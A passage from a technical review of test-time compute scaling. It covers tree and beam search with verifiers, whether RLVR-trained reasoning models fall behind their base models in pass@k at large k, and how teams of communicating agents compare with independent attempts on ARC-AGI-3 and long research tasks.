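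In a simplified setting with normally distributed scores, Li and colleagues prove that, for a large enough budget N, this search performs as well as best-of-N with a budget of N raised to some power above one. If scores vary as much between beginnings as within them, the power is 1.125, so 1,000 samples would match about 2,400 under best-of-N. The method also did better in their experiments on competition mathematics, but they measured the total reward score and not the number of correct answers, so the results do not establish higher accuracy. The paper also reports inconsistent scores for its main comparison.

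Tree search is slow because each round depends on the results of earlier ones. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, April 2026) describes a system that runs several rounds at once and stops searches that are unlikely to succeed. The system multiplies step scores between 0 and 1, so a solution's score can't rise as it gets longer. If the acceptance threshold is 0.3 and every partial solution is already below it, no continuation can pass. This condition stopped only about 5% of searches on MATH-500, so Kim, Lee and colleagues relaxed it by ignoring branches with a poor first step.

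These changes reduced 99th-percentile latency by a factor of up to 2.83 but did not improve accuracy. On MATH-500, Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.8% with the changes and 75.3% with ordinary tree search, while Qwen2.5 14B scored 87.6% with the changes and 88.3% with ordinary tree search. Tree search generated fewer tokens than beam search in these tests, the reverse of what Xu and colleagues found. In that comparison, Kim and colleagues gave tree search only 12 rounds, while their beam search kept eight solutions at every step.

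Outside mathematics, the evidence for search is weaker. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) used a language model to judge partial answers to open-ended questions. Beam search improved with larger budgets in every setting but sometimes did worse than a single direct answer, while best-of-N improved consistently as N grew.

### The cost of checking every step

Best-of-N scores each finished solution once, but beam search scores every candidate at every step. To finish 32 solutions, Yu and colleagues' search scored 256 candidates per step. At the maximum of 30 steps for a MATH solution, that is 7,680 scores, compared with 32 for best-of-N.

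The computation needed for each score depends on the verifier. A reward model the same size as the solver needs about as much computation to read a token as the solver needs to write it, so checking roughly doubles the total if the system stores the verifier's work on earlier steps. If the verifier has to reread the whole solution each time, ten equal steps require 55 steps' worth of reading instead of ten. A verifier that writes out its reasoning about each step needs far more computation.

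Published comparisons treat this cost differently:

| Comparison | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues | generation and the verifier, but not the estimate of difficulty |
| Yu and colleagues | finished solutions only |
| Dalal and colleagues | accuracy by beam width, with no matching of cost |
| Xu and colleagues | the solver's tokens, including discarded ones, but not the verifier's |
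| Li and colleagues | finished samples, each of which the reward model scores once under both methods |
| Kim and colleagues | total waiting time, including the reward model's |

Xu and colleagues' token counts are therefore an incomplete measure of compute, especially for the Qwen models, which act as their own verifiers and reason before judging.

Several methods reduce the number of verifier calls. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) first runs a rule-based test that takes very little computation, and the reward model scores only the steps that pass. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) concentrates verifier calls on the steps where the system is least certain. On MATH, this was more accurate than best-of-N, majority voting and beam search, with 44% fewer verifier calls.

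*GICA* (Amiri, V and colleagues) treats checking as a bandit problem, in which a system repeatedly decides what to test next based on the results so far. The method uses the results for one step to judge related steps in other solutions, and stops once it has identified the best solutions with enough confidence. On three mathematics tests, it was as accurate as checking every step, and it needed 4.6 times fewer verifier calls than competing bandit methods. Because it chooses among solutions the model has already written, it doesn't risk pruning a correct solution before the model can finish it.

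## Reasoning models against their base models at large k

Much of the accuracy of today's reasoning models comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on problems whose answers software can check. RLVR usually raises pass@1, but researchers reported in 2025 that it can lower pass@k at large k. When both models had hundreds of attempts per problem, the base model (the same model before RLVR) solved more problems than the trained one.

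GRPO, a widely used RLVR method, samples a group of answers to each problem and gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from them. On a problem with a success rate of 0.01, all eight are wrong 92% of the time.

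### The finding and the first explanation

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after RLVR. The trained models led with one attempt, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then passed them. With 128 attempts, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model led its trained version by about nine points on Minerva. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

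Yue and colleagues concluded that training only concentrates probability on solutions the base model could already produce. On AIME 2024, the base model solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two problems. A model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k, which suggests that new solutions have to come from outside the model.

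Some later work supports this reading. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model answered incorrectly at temperature zero before training and correctly afterward. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, but they were not very hard for it, since its average success rate on them was already 23.5%. The paper also found that much longer training brought further, modest gains in reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RLVR changes the probabilities of a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

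### Lucky answers and short training

One objection is that pass@k rewards lucky answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted a sample as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were right. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each solution's reasoning several times. The base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its trained version on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter measure at every k up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and 2025.

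Lucky answers are a concern on AIME, where 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer 64% of the time. But the stricter measure made little difference on two easier tests, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. The stricter measure also counts incomplete reasoning as a failure, which may penalize a base model that writes tersely. Yue and colleagues had read solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 that the base model had answered correctly. They also found that the base model caught up on programming tests, which are hard to pass by luck.

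Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the final answer can improve reasoning. If 30% of a model's solutions are sound, and sound solutions reach the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 20% of the time, GRPO gives sound solutions an average advantage of +1.00 and flawed ones −0.43. The argument fails on problems where a flawed method reaches the right answer more often than a sound one, and it covers only the training problems.

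The other objection is that training was too short. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) cites ProRL, a project in which prolonged training let a model solve more puzzles of a kind its base model was bad at. In the paper's own experiments, a model trained in stages reached 100% on a family of artificial problems designed to require new strategies.

In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile these results. They trained a network to recognize images from a data set in which some classes were much more common than others, then continued with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on the common classes reduced coverage. On the rare classes, it raised coverage at first, but coverage later fell as the network forgot the common ones. They argue that long training expands coverage in unfamiliar areas because the model has little to forget there,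 while in mathematics forgetting can hide the gains on hard problems.

### Testing whether two curves really cross

Both sides of this debate assumed the crossings were real. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) tested whether they could be due to chance.

Error bars at each k cannot determine whether the two models' curves cross. A 95% error bar has a 5% chance of missing the true value at its own k, but a crossing involves at least two values of k, which the researcher usually picks after seeing the whole curve. Dividing the allowed error rate by the number of k values overcorrects, because estimates at neighboring values, such as k = 100 and k = 101, reuse the same samples and are almost identical. In one simulation, that correction detected a real loss 11% of the time, compared with 22% for Yang's method.

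The method works on the difference between the two models:

1. For each problem, subtract the base model's estimated pass@k from the trained model's at every k, then average over the problems.
2. Multiply each problem's deviation from that average by a random number, using the same number for that problem at every k. Record the largest swing anywhere on the resulting curve, in standard errors.
3. Repeat this 4,000 times, and draw a band around the measured difference wide enough to cover 95% of those swings.

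A crossing counts only if the whole band is above zero at some k and below zero at a larger one.

Yang tested nine public RLVR models on 1,000 mathematics problems, with the usual limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. The four models taken from the study by Yue and colleagues all fell behind their base models between 25 and 74 samples. But only one of the nine, a 7-billion-parameter model, met the standard for a crossing, and its band dipped below zero by less than 0.1 percentage points. No model met the standard after correction for testing several models.

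These results leave open whether the models' pass@k curves cross, because the tests often had little statistical power. For the ProRL model at 16,000 tokens, the test had a 21% chance of detecting a loss of the estimated size, and an 80% chance would have required about 8,000 problems. Half of Yang's problems came from MATH-500, which Yue and colleagues had also used. None came from Minerva, so the nine-point gap on that benchmark remains untested.

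### Answers that run out of room

A sample that reaches the token limit before giving an answer scores zero, and base models tend to reach the limit more often than trained ones. The next table compares DeepScaleR-1.5B, an RLVR model, with its base model on the same 1,000 problems. Differences are the trained model's pass@k minus the base model's, in percentage points.

| Token limit | Base answers cut off | Trained answers cut off | Difference at k = 1 | Difference at largest k | Crossing |
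|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 | +0.5 (k = 64) | none |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 | −1.1 (k = 256) | visible, but could be chance |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 | −1.5 (k = 64) | supported |

Once both models had enough tokens to finish their answers, the trained model's lead at k = 1 shrank by more than half, and their pass@k curves crossed, which the short limit had hidden. On programming problems, a short limit instead put the trained models at a disadvantage. With 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR and ProRL both beat their base model on a single attempt, and neither showed a supported loss. With 2,000, they exceeded the limit more often than the base model did and fell behind it at every k.

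Yang collected 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data and drew 128 samples from each model with a limit of 32,000 tokens.

| Trained model | Difference at k = 1 | Difference at k = 128 | Where the loss begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | between 11 and 61 samples |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | between 12 and 63 samples |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | no loss seen |
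| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | no supported loss |

The token limit probably did not cause the two crossings, because it still cut off more of the base model's answers (7.8%) than of the trained models' (less than 1%). ProRL's prolonged training did not prevent a crossing, at least on competition mathematics. The two 7B models might still fall behind at more than 128 samples.

### A few problems that collapse

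Yang found that the data do not fit the simplest explanation for a crossing, which is that training makes easy problems easier and hard ones harder. On average, training raised success rates at nearly every level of difficulty, but problems that started out equally hard ended up with very different success rates. For example, the base model was right in 14 of 128 samples on each of two AIME problems. After ProRL training, the model was right in 105 of 128 samples on one of them and in none on the other, a gap too large to be explained by chance.

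That spread matters at large k. If a problem's success rate falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, pass@1 barely changes, but pass@256 drops from 1 − 0.99^256 = 0.92 to 1 − 0.9999^256 = 0.025. Improving on the same problem can add at most 0.08 to pass@256, which is already 0.92. Suppose a model has a success rate of 0.01 on each of twelve problems, and training raises eleven of them to 0.07 and lowers the twelfth to 0.0001. The average success rate rises from 1% to 6.4%, but average pass@256 falls from 92.4% to 91.9%.

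In the test with 1,060 problems, DeepScaleR and ProRL each failed in all 128 samples on 33 problems (3.1%) that the base model had solved at least once. Among the models that fell behind, the share was typically 2% to 3%. Leaving these problems out removes the crossings, but at the largest k this is guaranteed, because the trained model then solves every remaining problem that the base model solved. A more informative comparison left out the 33 hardest problems that the base model had solved, whether or not the trained model solved them, and the crossings remained.

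The answers are better evidence of a collapse. More than 99% of the trained models' samples on these problems ended normally with a final answer, and the grader had not missed any correct ones. A single wrong answer typically made up 51% to 58% of the samples, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems without a collapse. In about half the cases, that answer was already the base model's most common wrong answer.

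In one case the correct answer was 179/250, but the trained model answered 89/125 in 125 of 128 samples. It had identified the overlap that accounts for the difference, then rejected it. Giving the model the start of a correct solution helped little. On nine collapsed problems, it never succeeded when given the first 128 tokens, and succeeded only 17% of the time when given the first 4,096.

Yang attributes the different outcomes to how the base model's errors are distributed. In theory, this kind of training can raise every answer's probability to a power and then favor the correct ones. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 10% on two problems. On the first, one wrong answer has the other 90%, while on the second, 90 wrong answers have 1% each. After squaring the probabilities and rescaling them, the correct answer has a probability of 1.2% on the first problem and 53% on the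 second. The reward then multiplies the odds of the correct answer by the same factor on both, which may not be enough to make it likely on the first. Majority voting also fails on problems like the first, because the most common answer is wrong.

### Reinforcement learning and worked solutions up to k = 4,096

Public models differ in training data and methods, so Yang also trained five versions of one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four were trained with GRPO for 100 updates, three with different group sizes and one with a weaker penalty for moving away from the base model. The fifth was trained with supervised fine-tuning to imitate written solutions to 1,405 problems. The test had 3,000 new problems, with 4,096 samples on each of the 700 hardest.

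| Training | First falls behind | Problems ahead or behind at k = 4,096 | 95% band at k = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 4 | k = 214 | −10 | −0.97 to +0.30 points |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | k = 178 | −17 | −1.22 to +0.09 points |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | k = 234 | −16 | −1.21 to +0.14 points |
| GRPO, weaker penalty | k = 216 | −14 | −1.10 to +0.17 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning | never | +24 | +0.23 to +1.37 points |

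All four GRPO models fell behind the base model near k = 200 and stayed behind, but by small margins. Only the model trained with groups of eight met the full standard for a crossing, and at k = 4,096 all four bands include zero. The supervised model clearly leads the base model at every k. It gained 12 points on a single attempt, compared with 23 for GRPO with groups of eight, and it learned from solutions that the base model had not written.

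The supervised model also kept more variety than the GRPO models. In 256 samples, the base model gave an average of 18.2 different answers per problem, the supervised model 8.6 and the GRPO models 4.0 to 4.4. On a probability problem that called for Chebyshev's inequality, the base model was right once in 256 samples and the supervised model 39 times. The GRPO models were never right, and more than 80% of their answers used a normal approximation instead.

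These runs were short. DeepScaleR and ProRL trained for 17 to 30 times as many steps, so longer GRPO runs might end differently.

### What a crossing says about ability

A supported crossing shows that training made some problems much less likely to be solved within a given number of attempts, but the model may still have learned something new. On the 1,060 competition problems, DeepScaleR failed to solve 33 that its base model had solved, but it solved 12 that the base model had not.

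Both numbers are inexact counts of abilities lost or gained, because a model can fail in all 128 samples and still have a nonzero success rate. Some of the 45 problems may therefore have been counted as lost or gained by chance. When Yang drew up to 4,352 samples from ProRL on 22 problems it had apparently lost the ability to solve at the 16,000-token limit, ProRL solved nine of them at least once.

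The absence of a crossing does not prove new ability either, because the base model may have run out of tokens or may need more attempts than anyone drew. Almost any model would solve every problem with unlimited attempts, so "can solve" only has a practical meaning for a stated number of attempts.

A crossing at 11 to 63 samples also matters only to someone who can recognize a correct answer among the samples. With a single attempt, the trained models were better in every comparison in these tables. These studies tested models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't establish whether frontier models fall behind their base models at large k.

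### The price of a higher pass@1

In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (October 2026), Yinuo Liu argues that a loss at large k is unavoidable under certain conditions. Liu treats a model as a fixed set of solution strategies that it uses with different probabilities. Training shifts probability toward the strategies that succeed most often across all problems, and since the probabilities must add up to one, other strategies become rarer.

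The theorem assumes that each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can, so any rise in pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem. It also assumes that only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest problems. The success rate then falls on those problems too, and the base model must have the higher pass@k at large enough k.

Suppose strategy A solves each of nine problems in half its attempts, strategy B solves a tenth problem in half its attempts, and neither can solve the other's problems.

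| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Use of strategy A | 80% | 99% |
| Success rate on each of the nine problems | 40% | 49.5% |
| Success rate on the tenth problem | 10% | 0.5% |
| Pass@1 | 37.0% | 44.6% |
| Pass@100 | 100.0% | 93.9% |

Under the first assumption, a training method that made no problem harder would not improve pass@1. This assumption is strict because it can fail even when each strategy is the best at something. A good all-round strategy could replace the specialists without making any problem harder. Without the second assumption, some problem still gets harder, but the curves need not cross.

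Liu says the theorem settles the debate, but it can't show whether RLVR creates new strategies, because Liu's mathematical model fixes the set of strategies in advance. Liu trained no language models. One published set of results for Qwen2.5-7B fits the prediction. On a hard mathematics test, the trained model led its base model by 14.9 points at k = 1 and trailed it by 0.8 points at k = 256. On MATH-500, the same trained model had not fallen behind by k = 256.

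Learning from a stronger model doesn't always avoid the trade-off. Ge and colleagues studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates answers and learns from the probabilities a teacher model assigns to the possible next tokens at each step. They trained eight student–teacher pairs on two data sets each. The table shows how often a student improved at pass@1 but got worse at the largest k, which ranged from 128 to 1,024.

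| Subject | First training set | Second training set |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 10 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Programming | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Factual questions | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

On AIME 2024, one student model gained 7.8 points at pass@1 but lost 16.7 points, or five of the 30 problems, at pass@1024. On the programming test MBPP+, another student's gain grew from 2.3 points at pass@1 to 18.8 at pass@512. Lucky guesses may explain part of the difference between mathematics and programming. Three of the four mathematics tests were AIME exams, where training that narrows a student's answers also removes lucky guesses.

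Ge and colleagues also proved that a student can do worse at large k even if the teacher is more accurate on every problem. An update that brings the student closer to the teacher on one problem also changes the student's behavior on others, and may lower its success rate on a hard one. A developer choosing a teacher therefore needs to know how many attempts the student will get. Ge and colleagues developed a score that takes this number into account and compares two teachers before training. It picked the better teacher in 148 of 177 comparisons.

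## Independent attempts against communicating agents on ARC-AGI-3

Independent attempts can't use one another's discoveries. If one agent works out the rules of an unfamiliar game and then runs out of moves, the next agent has to work them out again. This matters little when each attempt is a short answer, but an agent may now spend hours or days on one task and produce many partial results that others could use. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that share partial results as they work do better than the same number of agents working alone.

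### The experiment

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small grid-world games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and how to win by playing. Each game has six to ten levels, and later levels depend on what the player learned in earlier ones.

Park and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra succeed easily on this benchmark, so the researchers chose one that still failed most of the games, leaving room for communication to improve the results. On each level, every agent could make up to five times as many moves as a human baseline. The researchers ran 64 single agents, 20 teams of three and 20 teams of five on each game.

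The agents on a team had no assigned roles and no manager. Each agent declared an approach that differed from its teammates' and posted its findings and failures in a shared directory. Agents were instructed to adopt a teammate's approach only when it had clearly produced better results, and to keep some difference even then. Each agent played its own copy of the game, so it could read how a teammate had passed a level but still had to pass that level itself. An agent that got too far ahead had to wait for the others before making another move.

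A team counted as solving a game if any member completed every level. For independent agents, the researchers applied the group-counting formula for pass@k to the 64 single runs. This formula likewise counts a group as successful if any of its runs solved the game.

### How many independent agents match a team

| Agents | Working independently | Working as a team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | |
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% |
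| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% |
| 13 | 4.7% | |
| 33 | 8.1% | |

The percentages are solve rates averaged over the 25 games. A team of three matched about 13 independent agents, or 4.3 times its size, and a team of five matched about 33, or 6.6 times its size. The advantage grew with team size, but Park and colleagues compared only two sizes and say returns may diminish beyond five agents.

All the successes came from four games. The column for 33 agents below is calculated from the single runs.

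| Game | Wins in 64 single runs | 5 independent agents | 33 independent agents | Team of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT09 | 6 | 40% | 99% | 100% |
| AR25 | 1 | 8% | 52% | 20% |
| SB26 | 1 | 8% | 52% | 15% |
| LP85 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 65% |

The team of five and the 33 independent agents have nearly equal averages but succeed on different games. The independent agents would do much better on AR25 and SB26, while only the team can solve LP85. The figure of 33 is also sensitive to chance, because it depends on a single successful run in each of two games. About 21 independent agents would have matched the team if each of those games had one more win, but if neither had any, the estimate for independent agents would not have exceeded 4% for any number of agents.

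The result for LP85 is the most convincing. Teams won 13 of 20 trials and single agents won none of 64 runs, a difference far too large to be chance. Communication also helped on games that no agent finished. On average, teams of five got further than the best of five independent agents in 18 of the 25 games and fell behind in the other seven, by at most 0.85 levels.

Teams produced nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of independent agents. Park and colleagues report that independent agents needed 3.8 times as many tokens as a team of three to match its performance, and 4.9 times as many as a team of five. Those ratios are hard to reconcile with the doubling, which would imply roughly 2 and 3.5, but on either calculation teams needed fewer tokens for the same performance.

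### Why sharing partial progress helps

Suppose a task has three stages. Agent A needs one hour for the first, six for the second and two for the third, while agent B needs five, one and four. Working alone, A finishes in nine hours and B in ten, so the better of two independent attempts takes nine. If each agent shares its solution to a stage as soon as it has one, the pair needs 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 hours.

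Park and colleagues use a simple probability model of this, in which each stage takes an agent a random amount of time and sharing progress takes none. Suppose five agents have four hours to finish ten stages, each of which takes one agent an hour on average. The chance that at least one agent finishes is 4% if they work independently and 99.5% if they share progress. With only one stage, the two chances are equal because there is no partial progress to share.

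The advantage shrinks if agents copy one another too closely. If the five agents pursue only two different lines of search, the team's chance of finishing falls from 99.5% to 28%. This is why the agents were instructed to keep their approaches distinct.

### Packing shapes and shrinking a classifier

Park and colleagues ran two further tasks in which agents could check their scores repeatedly. In the first, agents wrote a program to pack shapes made of small squares into the smallest possible rectangle. The score was the average share of the rectangle that the shapes filled. In the second, agents built a classifier for images of handwritten digits and tried to make its file as small as possible while keeping its accuracy at least 99.4%.

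| Task and model | Time limit | Best independent agent | Best team | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing, Sonnet 4.6 | 3 hours | 0.883 (60 agents) | 0.945 (20 teams of three) | 0.894 |
| Packing, Sonnet 4.6 | 72 hours | 0.891 (12 agents) | 0.910 (2 teams of four) | 0.894 |
| Packing, Opus 4.6 | 72 hours | 0.893 (12 agents) | 0.922 (2 teams of four) | 0.894 |
| Compression, GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 hours | 3,160 bytes (4 agents) | 1,957 bytes (1 team of four) | 2,461 bytes |

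In the three-hour packing run, agents built on one another's work. One agent proposed placing each piece where it would touch the most occupied squares, but its program was too slow for the idea to help much. A second agent rebuilt the method from the written description and made it fast enough to try every orientation of a piece. A third then also counted contact with the walls of the rectangle.

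The three-hour comparison is the fairest of the four because both sides had 60 agents for the same time. However, it compares only the best run on each side, so it doesn't show how an average team performs. The compression result comes from a single team. The previous best used for comparison is an open-source model that Park and colleagues retrained and compressed themselves, so a human expert might be able to produce a smaller file.

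### When independent agents did as well or better

Communicating agents spend effort reading and writing messages before they benefit from them. On ARC-AGI-3, independent agents led until each agent had produced about 400,000 tokens, and on the compression task they led for about the first hour. When Park and colleagues gave each agent in a team of five a fifth of the usual moves, the team did worse on LP85 and SB26 than a single agent with the full allowance.

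Communication also helps less when agents can't tell whether they are making progress. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that agents carry out in a command-line environment, and the official tests run only after an agent has finished. Sonnet 4.6 completed 52.5% of the tasks with one attempt. With two independent attempts, at least one succeeded on 62.4% of the tasks, while a team of two communicating agents completed 60.7%.

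The last two figures differ by less than two tasks, and Park and colleagues ran only two trials of the team. The comparison also favors the independent pair, which got credit if either of its two results passed, while the team had to produce one final result. For a user without the official tests, the team's eight-point gain over a single attempt may be the more useful number.

Two other studies from October 2026 also found that the benefit depends on the task and on how agents communicate. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, four communicating agents beat four independent ones by 13% on one optimization task at the same cost, but did slightly worse on another. Both kinds of group eventually stopped making much progress. *Ask on Demand* had agents ask their teammates for help only when they needed particular information, and a small trained model decided which requests were worth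 making. Groups of five, seven and nine all beat independent agents on simulated app and shopping tasks. Overall, asking on demand also used fewer tokens than sharing information at regular intervals.

### Several small teams instead of one large one

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) treated each team of agents as one sample, running several teams independently and keeping the best team's result. They used Qwen3.8-27B on 12 long tasks, including formal proofs, software exploits and programs for graphics chips, and gave every agent 12 hours.

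The best of ten teams of ten agents beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. The average gain was 27%. On the task of formalizing a theorem by Carleson, the best independent agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team 54.8. Independent agents were ahead by 7.9% on one chip-programming task and by 1.6% on a machine-learning task.

A single team of 100 agents scored 8% to 30% lower than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where the researchers tried it. On two of them it also did worse than the best of 100 independent agents. Average scores fell on all four tasks when a team grew from 64 agents to 100. The growing advantage that Park and colleagues saw between three and five agents therefore may not continue in much larger teams.

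The explanation uses the average and the spread of the scores. If scores are normally distributed with average μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N samples is

μ + σ·a(N),

where a(N) is the expected highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for 100. On a task of classifying the nodes of a graph, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5.

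| How 100 agents work | Calculation | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 independent agents | 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 | 81.7 |
| Ten teams of ten | 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 | 92.1 |

The teams lose some of the benefit of drawing many samples, but their higher average outweighs this loss. One team of 100 is a single sample, so its expected score is its average. The formula predicts a 12.7% advantage for the ten teams on this task, and the measured advantage was 17.0%. The formula correctly predicted which method would win on nine of the 12 tasks. It was least accurate where scores were far from normally distributed, for example because some agents had failed completely.

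### A longer attempt instead of more attempts

A model can also use extra computation to make one attempt longer. *Scaling inference* describes OpenAI's 2024 results for o1, whose single-attempt accuracy on AIME rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation it used.

Giving one agent a longer attempt has worked less well than adding attempts. Park and colleagues gave a single agent five times the usual number of moves, matching the total for a team of five communicating agents. The single agent never finished the game SB26, while the team finished it in 15% of trials and five independent agents finished it in about 8%. On LP85, the single agent's success rate peaked at 10%, while the team finished the whole game in 65% of trials.

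Wang, Chen and colleagues got a similar result with time instead of moves. On the graph task, doubling an agent's session from six hours to 12 raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. The same total hours would allow twice as many six-hour attempts. They calculate that, at the budget they tested, longer sessions would have been the better use of those hours only if the average had risen by about 3.4 points. Two agents working together for six hours gained 5.4 points.

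Whether a longer attempt helps may depend on how the developer trained the model. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organization Forethought, Tillman (2026) distinguishes methods that improve results only up to the amount of computation per task used in training from methods that keep improving them beyond it. He calls the second kind "compute extrapolation". A model trained with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task shows no compute extrapolation if it does no better with a million tokens than with 100,000.

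To keep a few unusually long training tasks from distorting the comparison, Tillman sets the boundary, N, so that 99% of training computation goes to tasks that use no more than N each. Two numbers then describe a method:

- The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising.
- The slope compares the gain beyond N with the gain that the earlier trend would predict. If accuracy rose by five points per doubling before N and rises by 2.5 afterwards, the slope is 0.5.

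Tillman counts o1 and DeepSeek-R1 among the models limited by their training. He believes AI companies began to overcome this limit only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. He expects progress to be easiest in areas such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can recognize small steps forward. Park and colleagues found that communication depends on much the same ability to recognize progress.

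Outsiders can't easily test this, because they don't know how much computation companies use per task in training. For the same reason, they can't tell whether the weak results from longer sessions came from Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.8-27B passing their training limits or from something else. Independent sampling has no such limit, since nobody has to train a model to make separate attempts.

### Parallel agents at AI companies

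AI companies already use communicating agents on a much larger scale. Park and colleagues cite a September 2026 report in which OpenAI attributed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, to a group of roughly 10,000 agents running at once. They also cite Anthropic's July report on an improved attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The key idea for the attack came from an exchange between two agents. These successes don't show whether independent agents with the same amount of computation would have achieved the same results.

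Anthropic compared coordinating and independent agents more directly in August. The coordinating agents found more software vulnerabilities, but they also used more tokens and searched more widely. In the area both groups searched, Claude Mythos Preview used about as many tokens per vulnerability whether or not the agents coordinated. On other tasks, agents sometimes conformed to one another's views or failed to pass on decisive evidence.

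Strong commercial models can also gain less from parallel attempts. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored high on their tasks, but its scores varied little between runs, so extra runs added little. They compared five GPT-5.6 Sol agents with as many teams of the much smaller Qwen model as the same money would buy. The Qwen teams won on four of eight tasks. On the Carleson task, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent beat one Qwen team, but eight Qwen teams reached 52.0 points against 47.9 for five GPT-5.6 Sol agents.
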